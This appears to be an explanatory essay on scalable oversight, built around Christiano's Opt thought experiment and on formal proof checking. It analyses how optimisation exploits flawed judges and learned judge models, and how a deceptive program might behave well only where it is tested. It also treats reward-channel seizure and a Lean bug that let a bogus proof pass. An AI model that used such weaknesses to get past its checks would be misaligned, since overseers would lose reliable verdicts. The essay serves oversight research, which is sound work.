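# Does the most convincing argument tell the truth? Perfect optimisation over arguments as a tool for overseeing AI

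## The question: an optimiser, a judge and the best argument

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems doing work that people cannot check unaided. In one family of proposals, the AI system gives an argument along with its answer. A judge, which may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program, reads the argument and returns a verdict or a score, and the overseer acts on the answer whose argument did best. But training or search then rewards arguments for convincing the judge, and a convincing argument may support a false answer.

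People need this sort of help for several reasons. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a correct answer may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Its other example is designing the best transit system, which takes more computation than a person can do. Sometimes the only obstacle is cost. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a language model that learns to write long legal contracts. A person could read and judge every passage of a contract, but doing so to produce a single training label would be unreasonably expensive.

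Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same situation with human experts in *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay on the Arbital wiki. In his example, finance professionals advise a consumer on what to buy. They care neither about the consumer nor about what is true, and the consumer has little time and can influence them only through their incentives. If the experts are rewarded for persuading, the consumer gets explanations "chosen to be maximally compelling" and has to tell good advice from bad by those explanations alone. With AI, this can go wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

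### A simple model

The model starts with a question and a list of candidate answers, exactly one of which is true. Each answer has a set of possible arguments, which includes every text up to some length that one could offer in its support, valid or not. The judge gives each argument a score from 0 to 100. An optimiser searches all the arguments for all the answers and returns the one with the highest score. Real optimisers search only a small part of the set, and every step takes computation. The model assumes a perfect optimiser that needs no computation, like the "magic box" in another of Christiano's thought experiments, so that the judge is the only remaining concern.

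Write B(a) for the highest score that any argument for answer a can get. The margin of the true answer is then

margin = B(true answer) − the largest B(a) among the false answers.

Picking the top-scoring argument guarantees the true answer exactly when the margin is positive. In that case, some argument for the true answer outscores every argument for every false one. If the margin is negative, some argument for a false answer outscores every argument for the true one, and the optimiser returns a false answer. If it is zero, a true and a false answer share the top score, and the tie-breaking rule decides between them. This is little more than the definition of the margin, but it reduces the problem to finding the sign of one number.

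The overseer can ask the optimiser for the best argument for each answer and see that the scores are 25 points apart. But the overseer cannot tell whether the margin is +25 or −25 without already knowing which answer is true, which is what they are trying to find out.

### Three questions with invented scores

Suppose the judge is a patient adult with a pocket calculator and no training in law or mathematics.

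| Question | True answer | Best score for the true answer | Best score for the false answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does 8,051 have a divisor other than 1 and itself? | Yes | 100 | 35 | +65 |
| Does this 300-page contract let the supplier raise the price mid-term? | Yes | 55 | 80 | −25 |
| Is the square root of 3 a ratio of two whole numbers? | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For 8,051, the best true argument is "83 × 97", which the judge keys in and confirms. It easily beats the best false argument, a confident report that every prime up to 89 leaves a remainder, which the judge finds only mildly convincing.

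The true answer about the contract depends on reading clause 14 together with a definition on page 212 and an exception in an annex. The judge follows this argument with effort and gives it a score of 55. The much more convincing argument for the false answer relies on a quotation from clause 3, which fixes the price for the term, and leaves out the annex.

The square root example comes from a forum comment by the AI researcher Akbir Khan. He says that one can argue plausibly both that the root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, so a non-expert who hears only one side would accept it, whichever side it is. If the judge gives both arguments full marks, the optimiser's choice carries no information. A mathematician acting as judge would reject the argument for rationality, and the margin would be large and positive. The margin therefore depends on the question, the judge and the set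 of arguments, and changing any of them can flip its sign.

### Uncorrelated with truth, or biased against it

The judge fails in different ways on the contract and the square root. On the contract, the judge is biased against the truth, so better search makes the false answer more certain to win, and the optimiser would never be right over many such questions. On the square root, the judge's score is uncorrelated with truth. Over many two-answer questions of that kind, with a coin toss to break ties, the optimiser would be right half the time.

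A known and constant bias is the less harmful of the two, since the overseer could just take the losing answer. But the bias is rarely constant. The same judge gets the contract wrong and 8,051 right, so an overseer who reversed every verdict would correct the first and get the second wrong.

If how convincing an argument is has no correlation with whether it is true, reversing the judge's verdict doesn't help. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He draws the Bayesian conclusion that such arguments shouldn't change his beliefs. Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability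 if the claim is false. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, that ratio is 1, and someone who was 70 per cent confident in the claim should remain so.

Alexander finally stopped being persuaded when he read other crackpots. Their theories contradicted one another, yet each seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he must be gullible about ancient history. An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can use the same test by asking for the best argument for each of two incompatible claims and checking whether both get the maximum score.

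AI judges can have the same problem. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model challenges another's answer and then accepts or rejects it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the accuracy of its verdicts fell to near chance, which the paper attributes to the judging model's lack of subject knowledge.

### Soundness and completeness

Many judges only accept or reject. Such a judge is sound if it accepts no argument for a false answer, and complete if every true answer has some argument that it accepts. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates the definition of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in which completeness concerns a run with the correct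 prover, while soundness must hold for a run with any prover, and so even for the most misleading argument in the whole set. Both properties allow a small probability of error.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a judge who rejects everything is sound and one who accepts everything is complete. A judge with both properties has a positive margin on every question, because they accept some true argument and no false one. But a judge who gives scores can have a positive margin on every question even if no single pass mark would make them both sound and complete. Suppose the best true and false arguments score 60 and 40 on one question, and 90 and 80 on another. Both margins are positive, but the pass mark would have to be above 80 to reject both false arguments and no higher than 60 to accept both true ones. Comparing the best arguments for rival answers can therefore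 work even when a fixed standard of proof does not.

With human judges, the two properties also trade off against each other. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, imagine an organiser who reviews a conference schedule that an AI model claims is free of conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however the model answers. More checks make a false claim more likely to fail, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. An organiser who wrongly fails one good entry in fifty would pass a good schedule only about 36 per cent of the time over fifty independent checks (0.98 to the fiftieth power).

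### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Truth may have an advantage in argument, because true claims have more real evidence behind them and people respond to evidence. But someone arguing for a falsehood can invent whatever evidence would work best. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did find an advantage for truth on questions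 with known answers. Language models won over people who disagreed with them 81 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated advantage was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90 per cent confident at the start, but only about 1 point for people at 50 per cent, and a person who needs an AI system's help to judge a question is more likely to resemble the second group.

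These are averages over the arguments that particular models produced, but the margin depends on the best argument on each side. A judge can therefore do well on average and have a negative margin, or do badly on average and have a positive one. Suppose arguments for true answers usually score about 70 and at best 90, while arguments for false answers usually score about 30, except for one that scores 97. A test on ordinary arguments would make the judge look excellent, but the margin is −7. In the 8,051 example, nearly every pair of numbers that one might offer as factors is wrong, so the typical argument for the true answer is worthless, yet the margin is +65.

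Even a modest search quickly finds false arguments that the judge accepts. If a judge wrongly accepts one false argument in a thousand, a system that draws a thousand of them independently has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and with ten thousand draws it almost certainly succeeds. A perfect optimiser needs only one such argument to exist. These arguments need not be exotic. Zhang and colleagues note that language models used as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judging model itself wrote them. A prover could exploit any of these biases. This problem is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target when it is optimised hard.

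Irving and Askell propose experiments on debate, in which two sides argue for competing answers before a judge, to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. An experimenter who picked debaters at random might see honesty win and miss that more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Training the debaters doesn't fully solve this, since a better strategy may exist that nobody has found. The same limitation applies to the "agent score difference" in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), which measures how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. It is the nearest thing to a measured margin, but an experiment can score only the arguments that its agents come up with.

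Changing which arguments are available can also change the result. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking one stayed at about 11. That is encouraging, but it depends on the model's tendency to follow the instruction, and an optimiser that only maximises its score has no such tendency.

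### NP: a short proof and a checker that cannot be fooled

In one large class of questions, the margin stays positive however hard the optimiser searches. This class is NP, the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a program can check quickly, meaning that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Finding 83 and 97 takes work, but multiplying them takes seconds, and no wrong pair of numbers will multiply to 8,051. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) write the checker as a function H(q, x) of a question q and an argument x. The answer to q is yes exactly when some x makes H accept.

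NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers, so "no" answers need separate treatment. One solution is to give "no" a fixed score of 50, and to give an argument for "yes" 100 if H accepts it and 0 otherwise. The correct answer then wins by 50 points, with best scores of 100 to 50 when it is "yes" and 50 to 0 when it is "no". The "no" verdict depends on the optimiser being perfect, because a weaker one may fail to find a proof that exists.

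The P versus NP question, which dates from 1971, is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody had proved it as of 25 November 2026, according to *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic analogue long considered a "warmup" for the main problem, as *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported. The answer to P versus NP would make no difference to an overseer whose optimiser is assumed to find proofs without using any time or computing power. The overseer would need only a fast and sound checker. A human judge is a doubtful substitute for that checker because, as Irving and colleagues grant, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect.

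## Christiano's cost-free optimiser as a tool for oversight

Most of what an overseer wants to know, such as whether a plan is good, can't be checked the way factors can. Christiano's Arbital essay compares two standards for judging actions. Under the reflection standard, an action is good to the extent that the judge would call it good after long, idealised reflection. Under the explanation standard, the judge decides after hearing a detailed explanation of the action's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems trained to be compelling would write the explanation.

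Christiano thinks the reflection standard is useful as a concept, but nobody can carry out an idealised process of reflection before approving a budget. (A separate proposal of his uses wagers on what the judge would conclude after full study.) A developer could build the explanation standard, but it is a good substitute only if the most compelling explanation leads the judge to the same conclusion as reflection would. In the simple model, reflection identifies the true answer and the explanation standard picks the answer with the highest B(a), so the two agree when the margin is positive.

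These explanations may depend on unfamiliar concepts, which need explanations of their own, and they would have to cover the evidence against a conclusion as well as the evidence for it. Christiano allows systems with different goals to write different parts. He leaves open whether any of this is feasible even in principle, since there may be a gap between the conclusions a system can reach and the ones it can convincingly justify to someone else. In the contract example, the true answer scores only 55 because of this gap.

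Christiano proposed studying the problem with people. The test needs a few experts, a judge who doesn't understand their field, a hard question and two to eight hours. The experts might be physicists, and the judge an undergraduate who has to predict the result of a new high-energy experiment. As in the finance example, the judge can rely only on the experts' incentives. The judge could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. The experimenters then compare the judge's answer with the experts' own, or with the truth if someone knows it. He also suggested having the same experts face several judges and then work together on better strategies, to make them more likely to find what works.

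How hard the test is depends on how good the experts are at misleading people. Christiano worries that they may "play nice", following the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would win, or may be bad at deception. If the judges did well, we would learn only that these experts found no winning argument for a false answer in an afternoon. He also expects the reasoning of AI systems to be much less familiar than that of human experts. This worries him more than the size of the gap in ability, because an expert with plenty of time is already far ahead of a layperson in a hurry.

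### Opt

A thought experiment can remove the experts' limits by assuming that the search is perfect. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), a short post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a magic box called Opt. Its input is a program U that reads a string of n bits and returns a number. Its output is the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = the x that maximises U(x), over all strings x of n bits.

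Opt takes only n times as much computation as running U once, whereas trying every string would take 2^n runs. If a helper could tell you whether each bit of the best string is a 0 or a 1, one bit at a time, n questions would be enough to find the whole string.

An argument of 8,000 bits is 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, or about 170 words. If U takes one second to score an argument, Opt finds the best one in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. Brute force needs 2^8,000 seconds, a number with 2,409 digits, while the age of the universe in seconds has 18. The simple model with its perfect optimiser treats Opt's two hours as zero.

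Nobody has such a box, and a general one would amount to a fast way of solving NP problems. Even a proof that P = NP might not provide one, because the algorithm could be too slow ever to use, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

A recent result shows that an algorithm can be faster in theory without being useful in practice. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about making a logical formula with n variables true, takes time exponential in n. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell only from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then rose to 96 after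 the proof that VP ≠ VNP. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. That algorithm is therefore no better than brute force for a search over 8,000-bit arguments.

### The two-call benchmark

Christiano uses Opt to define a simple AI system that is powerful and unsafe. The system collects data from many sensors, including a "reward channel" that signals how well it is doing. It then calls Opt twice.

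1. It searches over programs for a model M that predicts the sensor data well.
2. It searches over policies, which are programs that choose actions, for a policy π that gets a high reward when it interacts with M.

Fortnow had described learning in much the same way on Computational Complexity (2020), writing that if P = NP, one can learn by finding the smallest program consistent with the data.

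Christiano expects that the system may become good at acquiring power and resources to get its reward if it plans over a long period and its reward channel is hard to influence. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post in a comment, thinks the most obvious danger is that the system would try to seize control of the reward channel.

Christiano wants an aligned system that is as capable as the benchmark and costs almost the same. Ideally, the proportional extra cost would shrink to zero as the models get more complex, and at worst it would be a constant factor. If safety cost much more than that, developers would be under pressure to do without it.

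Christiano's own idea for meeting the limit is to find a policy π+ that answers questions using "everything π knows", including what π knows about acquiring influence. People could then ask π+ what to do. This requires finding an objective that rewards good answers and showing that some suitable π+ is only slightly more complicated than π. Christiano admits that "everything π knows" is hard to define precisely, but he means roughly what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after learning that π gets a high reward. Writing an objective for that seems to require something that can tell good answers from bad ones, which brings back the problem of the judge.

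### From policies to arguments

The following illustration combines the explanation standard from Christiano's essay with Opt from his post, though the post itself applies Opt to models and policies. For a fixed question, suppose a program J gives the text x a score J(a, x) from 0 to 100 as an argument for answer a. J is the checker H of Irving, Christiano and Amodei with a score in place of a yes or no. If we define U(x) = J(a, x) and give U to Opt, it returns the best argument for a, as scored by J. B(a) is that argument's score.

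An overseer can use this in more than one way. The search for bad behaviour, in the last row of the table, comes from Christiano's post, which lists it as one advantage of working with Opt.

| Use | What Opt maximises | Evaluations at 8,000 bits | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best argument for one answer | J's score for that answer | 8,000 | How convincing the case for it can get |
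| Best argument for each of two answers | J's score, once per answer | 16,000 | Which answer has the more convincing case |
| Search for bad behaviour | How bad a policy's output is on input x | 8,000 | Whether any input of that length triggers behaviour that the test counts as bad |

Asking for the best argument for one answer is safe only with a sound judge. In the contract example, a supplier's lawyer with Opt could ask for the best case that the price is fixed and get the argument that scores 80. An overseer who trusted anything above 75 would sign. Christiano's requirement that an explanation cover the contrary evidence should help, but Opt includes such evidence only as far as J gives points for it, and would then select whatever is easiest to dismiss.

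Comparing the best arguments for both answers works when the margin is positive. An overseer who only wants the winner can avoid almost half the evaluations by adding one bit to the string to mark which answer it supports, and running a single search of 8,001 evaluations. I would run the second search only if somebody is going to read the losing argument.

The losing argument can be worth having, because a person who reads both may notice that one cites an annex that the other leaves out. But Opt chose each argument for a judge who reads only that argument. Finding the argument that holds up best against the best possible reply requires a different search.

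The condition is harder to meet when the candidates are actions, as in Christiano's essay, because there are too many to list. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,000 bits describe an action and the other 6,000 argue for it. A single call then searches 2^2,000 actions and returns the one with the most convincing argument. The best argument for a good action has to be more convincing than the best argument for every bad action that fits in 2,000 bits, including the one that is easiest to defend.

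### A model in place of the human judge

Opt needs a program to score the arguments, so it cannot use a person directly. Even if it could, someone who spent a minute on each argument would need 8,000 minutes for one call, or more than three full working weeks. The overseer therefore has to replace the person with a model of that person, perhaps one trained on their past judgements. Opt then maximises the model's score, even where that score is wrong.

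Even a very good model makes a vast number of mistakes that Opt can exploit. Suppose its score is far from the person's on only one text in a trillion. There are about 10^2,408 texts of 8,000 bits, so it is badly wrong on roughly 10^2,396 of them. If it gives just one of these a score of 100, where the person would give it 5, Opt will choose that text over an honest argument with a score of 99. If such texts exist for both answers, both get 100, and the comparison is useless even when the person's own margin is large and positive.

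*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* makes the same point about ordinary training. When one model gives feedback to another, the second is trained partly to exploit the first's errors. Keeping the overseer's workings secret is weak protection, since researchers have often fooled models they could not look inside. Opt removes even that protection, because it takes the judge's program as input.

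The overseer can show the winning argument to the real person before acting on it, which would catch gibberish that scores 100. The overseer would then know that the model had failed, but still wouldn't have the argument that most convinces the person. They could correct the model and search again, but each correction requires another call to Opt, and the next winner might be no better.

### When finding nothing is good evidence

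The optimiser is more useful for finding inputs that make a policy misbehave. The overseer writes a test T(x) that runs the policy on input x and scores how bad the result is. If the highest score is zero, no input of the length searched makes the policy misbehave in a way that T can recognise. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because a policy that misbehaves on one input in a billion has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing a million random tests. Opt finds such an input in 8,000 evaluations.

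In a comment on Christiano's post, Buck concluded that an overseer can get a policy by any method, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run it if the search finds one. The worst outcome is then a system that does nothing. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes from Christiano the idea that we can be happy with a model that gets a high reward on average and always behaves acceptably. The test T therefore has less to do than a judge of arguments, since it only has to recognise unacceptable behaviour and the reward can cover average performance.

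T can make two kinds of error. If it flags harmless behaviour on even one of the 2^8,000 inputs, Opt will find that input, and the overseer may reject a good policy. This is wasteful, and an oversensitive test could rule out every policy, but it isn't dangerous. Missing bad behaviour is dangerous, though T only has to recognise one of a policy's bad inputs for the overseer to reject that policy.

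Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a policy has bad inputs, and that T would miss all of them in 1 per cent of such cases. Assume also that harmless policies always pass. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the policy is bad falls to about 0.25 per cent. If T would miss them half the time, the chance falls only to about 11 per cent. These figures also assume that nobody has trained the policy to pass T. Such training would favour bad policies that T misses, which would raise the miss rate.

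The same method works on arguments. The overseer can have Opt search for a flaw in an argument, using a program that checks whether each supposed flaw is real. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the post, compared this with cryptography. One researcher can find a flaw in a cipher and show it to everyone, but people trust that a cipher is secure because many have tried to break it and failed. If Opt found no flaw, that would be much better evidence, because it would have searched every possible flaw up to a given length.

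### Why Opt cannot run inside Opt

An overseer might want to search for the policy whose worst behaviour is least bad, rather than test policies one at a time. To score each policy, U would have to find its worst input, which itself requires Opt. But Opt accepts only ordinary programs, which can't call Opt. Buck described this in terms of complexity theory, saying that Opt is an oracle for NP, an imaginary device that answers NP questions, while this search needs an oracle for the harder class Σ2P. Questions in Σ2P have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds?" In this search, x is a policy and y is an input.

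Searching over policies and inputs together doesn't solve the problem. If policy A scores 100 on one input and 0 on another, while policy B scores 70 and 60, a search for the best pair returns A with the first input, although B has the better worst case.

The restriction comes from treating Opt as a black box. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast, something like Opt would be an ordinary program, and one copy could run inside another. Brute-force search is also an ordinary program, and Christiano considers a version of the benchmark that uses it, which somebody could actually run, though it would be terribly slow. He thinks this version should be easier to compete with, because designers could look inside the search and change it. If competing with even this version turned out to be impossible, he would be relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning. But simply putting one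 brute-force search inside another would square the number of runs, from 2^n to 2^2n, which is far more than a constant-factor increase.

The same restriction applies to debate. An overseer can find the most convincing argument for an answer and then, in a separate call, search for a flaw in it. If Opt finds one, a slightly less convincing argument for the same answer might have no flaw. To search directly for a flawless argument, the overseer would need to run a search for flaws inside the search over arguments. Dai asked whether this was why Opt gives no obvious way to do debate or amplification efficiently, since both correspond to classes above NP, and Christiano agreed.

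Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal to train a series of AI agents in which copies of each agent help to oversee the next. It can avoid nesting, because an agent that Opt has already found is an ordinary program and can be part of the next U. But it can require much more optimisation. Twenty agents of equal size would take twenty calls to Opt, compared with the benchmark's two. Christiano mentions that each agent could instead be twice as long as its overseer. The total optimisation would then be about twice what the last agent needs, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. However, he thought it more likely that a solution would avoid amplification altogether.

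Unlike Opt, real machine learning improves a model through many small steps, so the current model can help score the next step without a separate search. Dai asked what would stop a step from improving the model at its task while making it a worse overseer. Christiano proposed training on both, for example half on the task and half on the smaller questions that come up in overseeing it. He acknowledged that those questions change as the model does, and that the approach works only if learning both jobs is not much harder than learning one.

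### Policies that detect testing

Another commenter, Ofer, worried that when Opt searches over programs, it might return one that scores well but contains an optimiser with a different goal. Christiano replied that Opt could then search for any input on which the program behaves badly. Ofer objected that a deceptive program might behave well on an input because the overseers are able to check its behaviour there.

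Christiano didn't think this was a problem, because the search will find any input on which the program behaves badly, and if there is no such input, there is nothing to worry about. This is convincing for a fixed program, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and so can recognise a test only by something in the input. Suppose the program misbehaves only when it sees the two prime factors of some enormous number that nobody can factor. Human testers would never trigger it, but Opt would, because its search includes the string with the right factors. The argument does require that the input include everything the program can react to, such as its memory and the time of day, and that all of this fit within n bits, since a search over 8,000-bit inputs can't find a trigger that takes 9,000 bits.

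Ofer then asked whether Christiano was assuming a single program that could determine, for any input, whether the behaviour was bad. If so, Ofer doubted that anyone could write it. If only human researchers could judge the behaviour, Opt would have nothing to maximise. Christiano answered that he did hope for such a program, and that he expected to get it mostly by using Opt rather than by writing it by hand. He had also argued that if we can't test behaviour on a particular input, we are in trouble anyway, because we couldn't specify a good objective for training either. That is fair, but finding the test is still hard. To find it with Opt, we would first need a program that scores candidate tests, and a bad test that scored well would pass the policies that the search was supposed to catch.

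## Mathematical proofs: a program as judge and a language model as judge

Programs can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, though nobody has a program that can check whether a plan is good. These programs work on formal proofs, which the Swiss university EPFL defines as finite sequences of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. Checking such a proof is tedious but requires no judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every step.

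The usual proof that the square root of 3 is not a ratio of two whole numbers starts by supposing that the root equals p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 3q², so 3 divides p², and therefore 3 divides p. Writing p as 3r gives 3r² = q², so 3 divides q as well, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms. The same argument with 4 in place of 3 reads just as smoothly, but it "proves" that the square root of 4, which is 2, is not a ratio of whole numbers. The error is the step from "4 divides p²" to "4 divides p", which fails when p is 2.

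A hurried reader could miss this error. In Lean, the author has to justify the step, usually with a library theorem that a prime that divides a product also divides one of its factors. Applying that theorem to 4 requires a proof that 4 is prime. No such proof exists, so Lean rejects the argument.

### Why harder search does no harm

If the axioms are true and every rule leads only from true sentences to true ones, then every line of an accepted proof is true, including the last, no matter who or what wrote it. The best score for a false statement is therefore 0, whether the search tries ten texts or all 2^8,000. More search only raises the chance of finding a proof that exists.

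When people judge proofs, every wrong attempt takes up somebody's time. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A prize of 100,000 German marks, offered in 1908 for a proof, drew 621 wrong attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. If the entrants had written their attempts in Lean, a computer could have rejected them all.

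In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but they contributed no other Lean and no mathematics.

The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time trying to prove the lemma, but the mistake could not have got into the finished theorem.

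Even Opt, Christiano's imaginary search box, would take too long to find a proof of this size, because it runs the judge once for every bit of the answer. At an assumed 40 characters a line, 13 million lines come to about 4 billion bits. Building and checking the Fermat proof once takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, so 4 billion checks at that speed would take more than two million years. Claude was much faster because it had a published proof to follow and could split the work into 29,511 theorems.

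Lean is a sound judge but not a complete one. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can list the axioms, some true statements have no proof in that system. Such a statement and its negation both score 0, so the overseer gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

### The statement, the axioms and the checker's own bugs

The kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem and writes by mistake that n must be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No n meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true and has a proof a few lines long. An optimiser that was free to choose the statement as well as the proof could return this version and receive the highest score.

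In the Fermat project, people fixed the statement in advance. A third-party tool then confirmed that the theorem Claude proved exactly matched the one in a reference file, which relies only on Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The statement is one line long, so anyone who reads Lean can check it. A formal statement that software is secure, or that a plan is safe, would need many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof worthless.

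The names of the intermediate theorems are less trustworthy. Several are named after famous results by Mazur, Ribet and others, but Claude proved only the special cases that the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This doesn't weaken the final theorem. But Lean doesn't check names, so a person who relied on one of these theorems because of its name could be misled.

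The choice of axioms matters just as much, since an author can add new ones. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) formally states the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. It leaves out the proofs by using an axiom that makes every statement provable. This is a reasonable way to state a theorem before anyone has formalised its proof, but a judge that allowed the same axiom would accept one-line proofs of both Fermat's theorem and its negation.

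Lean also has a built-in placeholder for missing proofs, called "sorry". Anthropic set up the final build to fail if the theorem depended on a placeholder or on any axiom beyond the three standard ones that Mathlib uses. This build was necessary because the agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the other theorems used in its proof were correct. On the night the platform marked the theorem "Proved", one agent told the team that the honest description was still "pending the independent re-check".

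The checker is also software, and it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a string. When a program asks for one byte at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. The two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

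The bug was outside Lean's kernel. The bogus proof used an option that lets Lean accept the output of compiled code without checking it. This option appears as a fourth axiom when a user lists the axioms the theorem depends on, so a rule that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers finished fixing the bug five days after Trail of Bits reported it.

A bug in the kernel would be more serious. As a precaution, the Fermat team also ran the whole proof through nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, and nanoda accepted it. A false proof could pass both kernels only by exploiting a flaw they share. People are unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but a perfect optimiser would find it if it existed. An overseer could look for one by asking Opt for a proof that 0 = 1. If Opt found a text that both kernels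 accepted, either the kernels would share a bug or the axioms would be inconsistent. If Opt found nothing, no text of the length it searched could get an outright contradiction past both kernels.

### Errors in the published arguments

Mathematicians found the most serious known error in the proof of Fermat's theorem long before the formalisation. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and published the corrected proof in 1995. Claude formalised a later, simplified version. Mathematicians had by then accepted the theorem for three decades. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise it, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's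 *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors (Scientific American, 2015). That leaves far more room for unnoticed errors.

Minor errors in proofs are common enough that finding them has become a selling point. Scientific American reports that another company, Math, Inc., has systems that can detect and correct such errors in papers while translating the proofs into Lean. Human reviewers caught the critical gap in Wiles's proof, but they can miss smaller mistakes in papers that are read less closely.

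### When a language model grades the proof

Most proofs exist only in ordinary language, and formalising them takes a lot of work. The Fermat project used about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) of model output. Most arguments that an overseer cares about have no formal version. A language model can instead read a written proof and accept or reject it, which takes less work. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found that models that fail to solve a problem often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs, so the judge can't judge a proof by how elegant it looks.

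Such a grader sometimes accepts a wrong proof. How much this matters depends on how often the attempts are right. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right, and e the chance that the grader accepts a wrong one. Assume for now that right attempts always pass. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability a, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − a)e. Dividing the second by the total gives

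share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e).

The table uses a grader that accepts 5 per cent of wrong attempts.

| Chance that an attempt is right (a) | Right answers accepted, per 10,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 attempts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |
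| 0.1% | 10 | about 500 | 98% |

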